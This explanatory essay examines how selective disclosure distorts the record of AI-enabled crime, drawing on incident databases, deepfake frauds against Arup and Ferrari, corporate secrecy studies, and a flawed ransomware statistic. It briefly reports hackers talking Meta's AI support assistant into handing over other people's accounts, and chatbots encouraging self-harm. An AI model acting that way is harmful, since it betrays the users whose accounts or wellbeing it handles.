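# How selective disclosure skews the evidence on real-world AI misuse

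## How an AI-enabled crime gets into the record, or fails to

An AI-enabled crime is one in which the offender used an artificial intelligence system at any stage. This broad definition covers both a gang that clones a daughter's voice to extort money from her mother and a fraudster who has a chatbot correct the spelling in an email. *AI crime*, Maras's overview from the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, describes the use of AI in attacks on computer systems (hacking, malware), in older offences that computers make easier (fraud, harassment) and in the production of illegal content, such as sexual images of children. Nobody knows how common any of this is. Countries have no standard way of collecting data on AI crime, and Maras found information about it only in criminal cases, government press releases and news reports.

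Anyone counting AI-enabled crimes has to work from cases that somebody chose, or was required, to make public. This creates a risk of selection bias, which is error that arises when the cases people can observe differ systematically from those they can't. The bias comes from selective disclosure, which means publishing some cases and not others for reasons connected with what the cases contain. For example, a bank might announce a deepfake it caught but not one that fooled it. If cases went missing at random, even two public cases out of every 100 would, on average, reflect the true mix of methods, victims and losses.

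Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as attempted attacks. Turning a count of crimes into a rate requires dividing it by exposure. Uplift is how much more harm an offender can do with AI than with the best alternative. The fraudster with the corrected email committed an AI-enabled crime with almost no uplift, so even a perfect count of AI-enabled crimes would not measure how much damage AI had added.

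### From the crime to the database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel with six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a public database. The scheme is meant for all kinds of AI harm, from unfair credit scoring to car crashes, and it fits crime with some adjustments.

Before an AI-enabled crime can enter the record, somebody has to notice the harm. People notice an emptied bank account, but a company may never learn that an intruder copied its customer files. Failed attempts are even harder to see because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, attackers disclose nothing and failed attacks go unreported.

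Next, somebody has to recognise that AI was involved. This is obvious when a driverless bus hits a wall, but harder to see in a crime, where the AI has usually done what the offender wanted. A fluent phishing email written by a chatbot looks like one written by a person. Cases in which the victim sees or hears the AI's output are therefore probably more likely to be recorded. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from one of the main databases, is consistent with this: the most common purpose of the AI systems in it was making deepfake video, and 329 of the 426 entries under malicious use concerned fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. But deepfake fraud may also really be the most common AI-enabled crime. The tracker cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because it includes only cases that were recognised and recorded.

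The crime then has to be recorded, and the record has to last. A police officer may write down the sum lost and the account it went to, but not that the caller used an AI-generated voice. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first gave AI its own section in its report for 2025.

The record must then reach someone who will pass it on. Mengesha and colleagues point to data on security incidents collected by the telecoms company Verizon. Among large financial firms, about 87% of the recorded incidents in one year were confirmed data breaches, and about 96% in the next. Attackers don't succeed that often. The researchers think it more likely that disclosure rules push these firms to investigate breaches thoroughly, while the firms don't disclose failed attacks.

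The database applies the last two filters. Its editors or software must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

Each filter acts only on the cases that passed the one before, so a case's chance of reaching the database is the product of its chances of passing each of the six filters. Biases multiply in the same way. If one kind of crime is twice as likely as another to pass each filter, it is 64 times as likely to appear in the database, even though no single filter is badly skewed.

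### An invented example

The following numbers are made up, and they fold the six filters into four. Suppose that offenders commit 10,000 AI-enabled crimes in a year.

| Step | Share that passes | Crimes left |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders commit the crimes | – | 10,000 |
| Someone detects the crime | 60% | 6,000 |
| Someone recognises the use of AI | 20% | 1,200 |
| Someone reports it | 30% | 360 |
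| Someone publishes it | 50% | 180 |

The reporting rate, meaning the share of crimes that reach a given record, is 1.8% for the published record.

People also mistake ordinary crimes for AI-enabled ones, which skews the record in the opposite direction. Maras carefully describes voice-cloning cases as ones where investigators or victims suspected AI audio. Victims in these cases said they had heard a loved one screaming or begging for help. Some of them surely heard a clone, but a sobbing accomplice on a bad line can be just as convincing to a frightened grandparent. If 200 ordinary crimes enter the published record labeled as AI-enabled, the total rises from 180 to 380, and 53% of the cases are mislabeled.

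Ordinary crimes are so much more numerous than AI-enabled ones that, even if very few are mislabelled, the false cases can outnumber the true ones that get through. If a million ordinary frauds took place in the same year, 200 false labels would mean one mistake in every 5,000. The published total in the example is too low by a factor of 26, and most of the cases in it are false. The complaints that AI misuse goes uncounted and that the published cases are bogus could therefore both be true of the same list.

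Now let the police and the public become twice as good at spotting AI, so that recognition rises from 20% to 40%. The true cases in the record double to 360 and the total climbs from 380 to 560, a rise of 47%, while offenders commit exactly as many crimes as before. (If the new alertness also doubled the false labels, the total would reach 760.) In general:

published cases = (exposure × crimes per opportunity × reporting rate) + mislabelled cases

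An increase in the left side of the equation can come from any term on the right. Mengesha and colleagues raise the same problem with raw incident counts, which mix together how readily people report incidents, how widely AI has spread, and how much harm each use does. They propose a method of classifying trends that estimates exposure and harm separately.

### The records that exist

Researchers draw mainly on six kinds of record, which capture cases at different stages. Police complaints contain what victims chose to tell the authorities. Incident databases are public catalogues of AI harms, compiled mostly from news stories. Threat reports are companies' published accounts of malicious activity they have detected, sometimes on their own AI models. In victimization surveys, a sample of people or firms say what crimes they have suffered, whether or not they reported them. Insurance claims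 show the losses for which policyholders sought payment. Compulsory reports come from organisations legally required to notify an authority, which may keep the reports confidential.

Incident databases are the easiest of these to consult, and researchers often use them as a stand-in for the whole record. The two most important, which work very differently, are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

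People build the AI Incident Database by hand. Contributors submit reports, usually news articles they happened to read, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions by the spring of 2026, and just 123 named contributors made 4,932 of those submissions. A table on the database's site credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, far more than the 156 from all anonymous submitters together or the 93 from the next named person. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers on the site's front page had reached 1828.

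*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each entry to have a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The AI must also have made a difference, so editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. This test is narrower than "used AI at any stage" and excludes a fraudster who only used AI to correct an email. Most failed attempts are also left out. A voice-cloning scam that a bank clerk interrupts can qualify as a near miss, but editors should not admit every blocked attack. The database therefore contains almost no data for estimating exposure, and Atherton and McGregor warn against reading its counts as rates.

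They are equally open about mislabelling. The database holds public allegations that its editors do not independently adjudicate, so many of its titles include "purportedly" or "reportedly". Editors may reclassify or remove an entry if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, but this safeguard works only if someone does that reporting.

The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. Language models then sort the events that touch on AI, about 1,000 a day, into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) and unrelated news. The models classify each event first from a summary and then article by article, and the event gets the label given to the majority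 of its articles. The document gives two figures for how many incidents or hazards this produces, 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, and by mid-September 2026 the OECD put the combined total at about 17,629.

The monitor is roughly ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, but it does not hold ten times as many crimes or accidents, partly because it includes hazards. It also gathers articles for only four days after an event, and later ones are likely to start a new entry. This matters for crime because an arrest, an indictment and a verdict can be months apart. Some general stories about a type of harm are also entered as single incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for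 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed the duplicates and general stories, one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

They still regard such databases as a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many go unreported. For crime, that holds only if the crimes wrongly labelled as AI-enabled are fewer than the AI-enabled crimes missing from the databases.

Entries also vary in how much harm they cover. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database listed a Taiwanese romance-scam ring as a single incident. Prosecutors allege that the ring used voice cloning to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). Earlier that year, the database's editors had given separate entries to two Florida households that scammers had targeted with AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs.

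### Who appears too often, and who too seldom

Both databases, and a third public catalogue called AIAAIC, start from the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools the three into 9,705 entries, 7,027 of them from the OECD, but pooling cannot add cases that no journalist covered. Mengesha and colleagues expect the best coverage for sudden, dramatic harm to articulate, English-speaking victims with resources, and the worst for slow or diffuse harm to poor or remote victims. Atherton and McGregor add that prominent companies and wealthy countries are probably over-represented, and that events inside private organisations are probably under-represented. The under-representation of private organisations matters for crime because a firm that has been robbed may prefer not to disclose it.

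Research that relies on these catalogues has the same limits. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, lists the over-representation of large, English-speaking AI companies as a limitation. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children but includes no child's own account. Every incident reached the record through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

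The record also depends on what the database's editors look for. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, 27 of them scams, impersonation and related fraud. At least 15 of the 148 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Kosovo's count was this high because Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around its election, read the local press and worked backwards. This suggests that similar searches might turn up many more incidents in other countries whose newspapers few outsiders read.

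These distortions also change over time, which makes trends harder to read. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public interest in AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. It suggests that under-reporting dominates, but presents this as a judgement, not a measurement. The OECD observes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* therefore tracks shares of coverage, which measure what newsrooms publish and are only indirect evidence of harm.

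There are four competing views of this record, each making a claim about a different part of the invented example. The first is that most misuse is hidden, so the 180 true cases represent thousands more. The second is that AI's role in crime is exaggerated, and that the 200 false labels matter most, along with the true cases in which AI added little. The third is that AI companies' own records are the best guide, because a company can see what an offender asked its model to do whether or not a victim ever notices. The fourth and most cautious view is that the data cannot yet support a trend in either direction, because nobody knows how the percentages in the table change from year to year.

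## The view that most AI-enabled crime goes unreported

The argument for this view is that nearly everyone who learns of an AI-enabled crime has a reason to keep it quiet. Victims are embarrassed, their lawyers expect lawsuits, and the police want to protect their investigations. If these motives are as strong as they seem, the public cases are a small part of the total and probably the less damaging part.

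Researchers have studied unreported cyberattacks for far longer than unreported AI-enabled crime, so most of the figures on underreporting come from ordinary hacking. These figures are good evidence that companies hide attacks, but they don't show whether victims hide AI-enabled crimes more than other crimes, which is harder to establish.

### Reputation

Someone tricked by a cloned voice into sending their savings may tell nobody out of shame, or because reporting seems pointless. A defrauded firm also has to consider its clients, who may wonder whether their own money is safe, and its investors. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that share prices fell when companies first disclosed a hack, although the reaction was short-lived.

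If reputation drives disclosure, firms should be more willing to talk about deepfake attempts that failed, which make their staff look alert, than about ones that succeeded, which make them look gullible.

The best-known success is the Arup fraud of 2024. A finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call on which the chief financial officer and all the other participants were fakes. According to Fortune (2024), the employee put aside his initial suspicions and sent the criminals HK$200 million (about US$26 million) in 15 transfers.

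The police received a report on 29 January and spoke to the press six days later. They were fairly open about the method, as Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported. The criminals had found footage of the executives on YouTube, used it to imitate them and recorded the videos in advance, so the figures on the screen never conversed with the employee. But the police did not name the firm, and according to Legal Dive they also kept the employee anonymous. Arup's name came out only in May, more than three months after the police had gone public, when the *Financial Times* confirmed it through two people familiar with the matter.

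Arup then confirmed to CNN's Magramo that the criminals had used fake voices and images, but it would not give details while the investigation was open. It added that the fraud had not affected its financial stability. ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* put the firm's profit for its latest financial year at $66 million, so the theft equalled almost two-fifths of a year's profit.

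Arup is therefore only a partial example of the hidden crime that this view describes. The firm went to the police within weeks at most, and the police recorded the use of deepfakes, but Arup withheld its name and the details. Outsiders could count the case from February onwards, but they couldn't ask the firm how its payment controls had failed. They might not have known about the case at all if the Hong Kong police hadn't publicised it. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reported that the police considered it the first scam of its kind in the city. Novelty is a good reason to hold a briefing, so the police may not hold one for later frauds of the same kind.

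A year later, the World Economic Forum interviewed Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, in *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). He said that firms should talk openly about what is happening to them and that, as he understood it, such frauds were more common than many people think. Greig is well placed to hear what other firms won't say in public. But he gave no number, and because his own firm became famous for falling for a deepfake, he has some motive to believe that many others did too.

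Greig also preferred to call the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering". In his view it wasn't really a cyberattack, because the criminals had not broken into any system or touched any data. A firm that thinks the same way could record a deepfake fraud as an ordinary payment fraud, so a count of AI-enabled crimes could miss it. A law that requires firms to report stolen personal data would not apply either, because no data was taken.

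Firms may be reluctant to publicise even the attacks they foil. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages and then a call from someone who sounded exactly like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, down to his southern Italian accent. The executive asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Although the story reflected well on Ferrari, the company declined to comment, and *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) relied on people who asked to remain anonymous. The OECD's incident monitor then included the leaked story in an automated entry, *Ferrari Executive Thwarts Deepfake Scam Attempt* (2024).

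Ferrari and Arup both kept quiet until insiders talked to journalists, though the attempt on Ferrari had failed and the one on Arup had succeeded. Lepido also mentions a failed attempt, reported in the press that May, to impersonate Mark Read, the chief executive of the advertising group WPP, on a Teams call.

Whether failures get more publicity than successes depends on how many of each occur, not just on the two failures and one success that became public. If criminals fail 50 times for every time they succeed, and the public record holds two failures for each success, then any given success is 25 times as likely as any given failure to become public. Nobody knows the real ratio of failures to successes, and three cases are too few to settle the question. They do show that a firm may stay silent even when it has nothing to be ashamed of, which suggests that embarrassment isn't the only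 reason for silence.

### Lawyers and unwritten reports

Legal risk gives a firm another reason to stay silent. Customers whose data leaked may sue, and so may shareholders. Regulators may open an inquiry. All of them will want the investigators' account of what went wrong.

In the United States, lawyers try to keep them from getting that account. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communication between a lawyer and a client. A related rule, work-product immunity, protects material that someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit. If the victim's outside lawyer hires the forensic investigators, one or both rules may protect the investigators' findings. The claim to protection is much weaker if the company hires the investigators itself.

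*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

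The practice had become more common after courts refused to protect the reports of two companies, the bank Capital One and the convenience-store chain Rutter's, from disclosure. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of his cases used to produce a written report, but that at most a quarter now did. Lawyers have usually helped to word the reports that do exist, and one lawyer told investigators to leave out adjectives and adverbs.

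Selection bias depends most on which cases get a report. Several lawyers said they were more likely to ask for one when attackers had breached a well-protected client. They were unlikely to ask when the client had very poor security or had responded badly, or when a lawsuit was likely. This is selective disclosure before anyone has decided whether to publish, and researchers, journalists and courts can't later obtain a report that was never written.

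Insurers and the authorities don't supply the missing information. Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers almost never receive anything in writing from the investigators whose bills they pay. A broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them keep a copy or photograph them. Lawyers also routinely refuse to give documents to regulators and the police, since some courts treat sharing a document with one outsider as giving up the right to withhold it from others. Some won't even share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as file hashes or server addresses that let other firms check for the same attack.

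Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. They also didn't record the interviews, because recording made people uncomfortable. But law firms still give this kind of advice openly. In January 2026 a legal journal republished Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, which tells breached organisations to make privilege a priority from the start. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* warns that regulators, plaintiffs and shareholders will seek unprotected reports, though it says the aim is to allow candid legal analysis, not to hide adverse facts.

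We can only infer how far this applies to AI, because the interviews took place before most criminals had access to good generative AI. An investigator who suspects that an attacker used a language model may tell a lawyer by phone, and the suspicion may go no further. But AI could also make a written report more attractive. A lawyer who wants to show that a client was breached despite sound defences would probably welcome a written finding that the attackers used a flawless AI imitation of the chief executive, and would be much less happy with a finding that someone had a weak password. If lawyers think this way, AI would appear in a larger share of written reports than of attacks.

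### The attacks that companies withheld

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, found a way to study attacks that companies had tried to keep secret. They collected 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015 and sorted them by how the company had handled disclosure. They counted an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. They then compared how far share prices moved, relative to the market, once investors knew about the attacks.

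| What the company did | Attacks | Share price within 3 days | Share price within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the attack | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld it until an outsider found it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Treated it as immaterial once it was known | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Over a month, companies' share prices fell about five times as much after a cyberattack they withheld as after one they disclosed. The fall after disclosed attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose the milder attacks and hide the worse ones. Earlier studies underestimated the damage because they looked almost entirely at attacks that companies had announced.

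Part of the larger fall could be punishment for the cover-up rather than a reflection of the attack's severity. The researchers controlled for this and still found that withheld attacks were worse. Withheld attacks also looked worse on their two other measures, though neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. The companies' own estimates of damage averaged 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, based on only 13 and 19 cases respectively.

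The researchers also estimated when silence pays. Investors can't see whether a quiet company has suffered an attack, so they mark its shares down slightly to allow for the possibility. In the model, the markdown equals the probability that silence conceals an attack, *p*, multiplied by the average loss from a concealed attack, *L*. A manager who knows the true loss discloses it if it is smaller than this markdown and keeps quiet if it is larger. At the point of indifference, the loss *T* satisfies:

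*T* = *p* × *L*, so *p* = *T* / *L*

The estimate of *L*, based on withheld attacks that came to light, is 3.56%. Nobody observes *T* directly, but managers should disclose every loss between zero and *T*, so if those losses are evenly spread, their average is half of *T*. The average for disclosed attacks was 0.72%, which makes *T* 1.44% and *p* about 40%. The three-day figures give a *p* of 45%.

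This 40% is how strongly investors must already suspect an attack before managers find it worthwhile to admit one, not the share of attacks that companies conceal. Investors are rarely that suspicious of any particular company, so the model predicts that the most damaging attacks will usually stay secret.

The data can't confirm that directly, because all 47 withheld attacks eventually became public. The ones nobody discovered might be worse, or so small that nobody noticed them. Amir and colleagues point out that listed companies disclosed only about 300 attacks in six years, while Verizon counted more than 20,000 breaches in the American private sector. But most American firms are not listed, so the gap is weak evidence of concealment.

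*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the three researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says that companies usually justify withholding an attack by calling it too minor to disclose. In the researchers' opinion, the real reason is probably litigation, since lawsuits follow almost every disclosure. Their own results complicate this, because high-tech companies, which they treated as facing a high risk of litigation, made up 22% of the disclosing companies and 9% of the withholding ones. Shareholders can sue over a cover-up as well as over a breach, so legal risk can also push a company to disclose. The researchers concede that technology companies may simply be quicker to find and fix attacks. Disclosing companies also had more stock analysts following them (14 on average, against 10) and fewer weaknesses in their financial controls, which suggests that companies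 stay silent when they think they won't be found out.

This last finding gives the hidden-crime view its best argument about deepfake fraud. Data breaches tend to become public. Customers and card companies exposed the theft of 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target, and the hackers who broke into LinkedIn posted the stolen passwords themselves. When a firm pays a thief who used a deepfake to pose as an executive, only the firm, its bank, the thieves and perhaps the police know. The model therefore implies that managers conceal such frauds more often than breaches. But it implies the same about invoice fraud committed without AI, such as with a forged letterhead.

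### What companies tell their investors

Two recent studies look for AI incidents in the documents that listed companies file with the US securities regulator, the SEC. Readers could easily take the results as proof of mass concealment, so it matters how the studies matched incidents to filings.

*Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, sorts AI incidents and the warnings in company filings into 24 types of risk, such as fraud or security vulnerabilities. In each of its 1,901 incidents, at least one listed company built or operated the AI system. It counts an incident as missed if the company did not report it separately and did not mention that type of risk in either the filings in force when the incident began or its next regular filing.

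This is a lenient test, because a general warning is enough to pass it. In April 2026 hackers talked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over other people's Instagram accounts. The incident counts as covered because Meta's annual report that January, before the hack happened, had warned about vulnerabilities in its AI systems.

Even so, the researchers found that companies had missed 950 of the 1,901 incidents, or 50%. They had missed 42% of the incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation. The companies themselves had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, fewer than 2%.

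None of this shows that the companies hid anything. The law requires them to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and one scam advertisement is not important to the finances of a company the size of Meta. Every incident in the sample was also already public, since the sample came from incident databases.

A more basic problem for AI-enabled crime is that the study relies on filings from the company whose AI system was involved, which is usually not the victim. When criminals run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, the study checks what Meta told its investors, but the people who lost their savings don't file with the SEC. In many crimes, nobody knows whose system the offender used. The databases name no company as the builder or operator for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use. Incidents of malicious use make up 43% of the full collection but only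 8% of the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match.

The missed share also depends on the wording of filings. It drops from 50% to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counts as a match. The share also fell over time, from 68% of incidents in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies added general language about AI after the release of ChatGPT. Over the whole period, companies rewrote a warning to reflect a specific incident in only about 1% of cases.

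Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, set a stricter test by asking whether a company had mentioned the event itself within 12 months. They matched 307 entries in the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies. Four incidents received a specific disclosure, and three more appeared only through a legal consequence. The other 300, or 97.7%, had neither. These seven exceptions included expensive failures, such as a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow. Chincholikar and Chawla say their figure does not imply anyone broke the rules. No American law required companies to report AI incidents as such during the period, although a separate rule covers material cyberattacks.

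A researcher can't use securities filings to count AI-enabled crimes. A fraud could be missing from them because the company hid it, because it cost too little to matter, or because the company was never the victim.

### Official secrecy

Police, banks and intelligence agencies also know of cases they don't publish. In the Arup fraud, the police withheld the victim's name, and Arup later cited the open investigation as its reason for withholding the remaining details. Such secrecy is often legitimate, because it may protect a witness or stop a gang from learning what detectives know.

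An American agency investigating an attack can ask the victim to delay disclosure, but such requests don't seem to explain much corporate silence. Amir and colleagues looked for them among the 47 withheld attacks they examined and found none.

Police forces may publish no figures on AI-enabled crime because they don't record whether AI was involved, not because they are withholding the figures. In Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, researchers from Lancaster and the Alan Turing Institute call for a national taskforce to gather data from across British law enforcement and log how criminal groups use AI. They describe a substantial acceleration in AI-enabled crime, but base this on four months of consultation and interviews with officials and industry, not on a count.

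Other reports go only to a restricted audience. According to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the American non-profit MITRE runs a channel for companies to share incidents such as voice cloning in confidence. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

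The argument about banks and intelligence agencies rests on the rules they work under. American banks must report suspicious payments to the Treasury, and federal law forbids them from telling the customer. Intelligence agencies classify much of what they learn about foreign hackers. Both probably know of cases of AI-enabled crime that no database contains, but these rules give no basis for estimating how many.

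Researchers also lose less information when a crime is reported confidentially than when it isn't reported at all, because an authority could still publish monthly totals without identifying any victim. The Hong Kong police in effect did this when they disclosed a single case without identifying the victim.

### Whether AI-enabled crime is more hidden than other crime

All this evidence makes it very likely that the published cases of AI-enabled crime are only a fraction of the real number. It doesn't follow that people underestimate how much of crime involves AI, because victims conceal ordinary crimes too. What matters is how the two reporting rates compare:

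recorded ratio of AI-enabled to other crimes = true ratio × (reporting rate for AI-enabled crimes ÷ reporting rate for other crimes)

Suppose 20% of all frauds involve AI, or one for every four that don't. If victims report all frauds at the same rate, whether 80% or 2%, AI's share of reported frauds is also 20%. If they report AI-enabled frauds half as often as others, there is one reported AI-enabled fraud for every eight others, and AI's share falls to 11%. If they report them twice as often, it rises to 33%.

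None of the studies above measures the reporting rate for AI-enabled crimes separately from the rate for other crimes. Amir and colleagues studied attacks from before 2016, and Schwarcz and colleagues didn't ask about AI. The strongest reason to expect a lower rate for AI-enabled crimes is ignorance rather than secrecy, since victims may not know AI was involved. There are also reasons to expect a higher rate. A victim may find it less shameful to admit falling for a perfect copy of a daughter's voice than for a badly spelled email. The police and the press have been more interested in new kinds of crime than in old ones. An executive has more to gain from blaming an advanced technology than from admitting that one employee could send HK$200 million because of a video call.

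Some incentives also favour disclosure. Listed American companies now have to disclose material cyberattacks, and a firm that wants the police to trace its stolen money has to report the theft. Clear duties appear to change behaviour. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on their knowledge of an undisclosed attack when state law plainly required them to report it than when reporting was largely up to them. This is only indirect evidence about disclosure, but it fits the earlier finding that companies under closer scrutiny disclose more.

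The worst cases may not be the most hidden, because journalists have the most reason to pursue the same large losses that companies have the most reason to conceal. Arup's name came out because a loss of HK$200 million was large enough for a newspaper to investigate. A firm that lost HK$2 million could probably have stayed anonymous. The public record may therefore include very large frauds and harmless failures but leave out the moderate losses in between.

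Supporters of this view also tend to blame secrecy for too much of the gap. In the invented example, 180 of the 10,000 crimes reach the public. If every victim who knew about the AI reported the crime, and somebody published every report, the total would rise to 1,200. The other 8,800 would still be missing, 4,000 because nobody detected the crime and 4,800 because nobody realised that AI was involved.

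## The view that AI's role in crime is exaggerated

Some incident responders, whom companies call in after an attack to find out how the intruders got in, say that AI plays a much smaller part in crime than the published statistics suggest. Many of those statistics come from firms that sell protection against AI-enabled attacks. The intrusions that responders investigate mostly begin in ways that were common before ChatGPT existed.

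Attackers log in with passwords stolen by malicious software, or they exploit unpatched flaws in internet-facing devices. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont calls these methods "the classics". Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that any serious incident response company would give the same answer. Of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, he says, "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing".

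A security vendor can bias the record without inventing anything. Suppose a company analyses its data in two ways and finds AI in 80% of attacks by one method and in 3% by the other. The 80% makes a better press release, and the company probably won't publish the 3%. This kind of selective disclosure adds false cases to the record when the vendor stretches the meaning of "AI attack". Victims' silence has the opposite effect, because a firm that hides a deepfake fraud keeps a true case out of the record.

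Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, thinks the problem has spread to universities. In a LinkedIn post about a paper that had just disappeared from MIT's website, he complained that technology companies had for some time been passing off marketing as academic research.

### The paper behind the 80.83%

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. It attributed 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks it recorded (80.83%) to what it called AI-enabled groups. Two of its four authors were at MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, and two were at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

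The 2,272 figure is the total number of attacks by eight gangs. LockBit accounted for 815, RansomHub for 548 and Akira for 314. ALPHV and BlackBasta had 344 between them (the paper is inconsistent about which had 189 and which had 155). Cactus had 93, DragonForce 84 and FunkSec 74. Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by a gang they had classed as a user of AI, without asking whether AI had played a part in each one.

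The result therefore depends almost entirely on which gangs are on the list:

| Attacks counted as AI-driven | Number | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All those by the eight gangs | 2,272 | 80.8% |
| The same, without LockBit | 1,457 | 51.8% |
| The same, without LockBit and RansomHub | 909 | 32.3% |
| FunkSec's only | 74 | 2.6% |

The result changes by 29 percentage points depending on a single judgement about LockBit. LockBit rents its ransomware to many separate criminals, so one criminal's use of a chatbot is weak evidence that the others used one.

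Counting by gang can be reasonable. If AI helped write the ransomware that a gang uses in all its attacks, every one of those attacks is an AI-enabled crime in the broad sense. FunkSec is the best candidate. Siegel and colleagues cite a source from the security company Check Point that describes the gang's ransomware as AI-powered.

The paper's sources for the other seven look much weaker. For four of them, it cites advisories on how the gangs operate from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. For Akira, it cites a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which isn't evidence that its 2024 attacks were AI-driven. All eight gangs also appear in a list of 29 groups, for which the paper cites a Microsoft blog post and a list on the code-sharing site GitHub.

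The denominator is also wrong. Another table in the paper lists the ten leading "AI-associated" gangs, which are the same eight plus Play, with 340 attacks in 2024, and Medusa, with 199. The ten gangs' attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811, so the total that readers took for all ransomware attacks covered only those ten gangs. Since the table labels all ten as AI-associated, the AI-associated share of that total should have been 100%. The total excludes attacks by any other gang, so the eight gangs' share of all ransomware attacks must have been below 80.83%.

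The data also has smaller errors. The text presents the 2,811 attacks as covering 2023 and 2024, but the table shows they are all from 2024. The table also attributes 34 attacks in 2023 to FunkSec, but *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), the annual survey by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, dates the gang's emergence to late 2024.

Much of the mockery concerned the paper's examples. The paper presents WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, as AI-powered, along with Maze and Conti, two later kinds of ransomware that also predate ChatGPT. It also treats ordinary programming as a sign of AI, including ransomware that switches off antivirus software or skips system files to save time. Hutchins pointed out that several of the gangs had disbanded before 2023, and one before the first GPT model. He must have meant gangs among these examples, because all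 eight in the count were active in 2024. This criticism shows how loosely the paper uses the term "AI", but it doesn't affect the figure of 2,272.

He criticized the count itself for including any gang known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", with no explanation of how the authors knew. He had tracked many of the gangs in his own job and said they did not use AI.

### Commercial ties and the withdrawal

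Vidit Baxi, one of the Safe Security authors, co-founded the company. Techzine reported that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. The paper urged executives to manage cyber risk with AI, and Safe Security sells software for managing cyber risk. The cover page disclosed part of this by listing the authors' employers. The figure's arithmetic would be just as bad without these ties, but they may explain why nobody stopped the figure before publication.

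The claim became stronger as it was repeated. The body of the paper attributed the 2,272 attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", while the subtitle called them "AI-Driven". By September, Sivesind (2025) was telling security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic came from comprehensive, real-world data.

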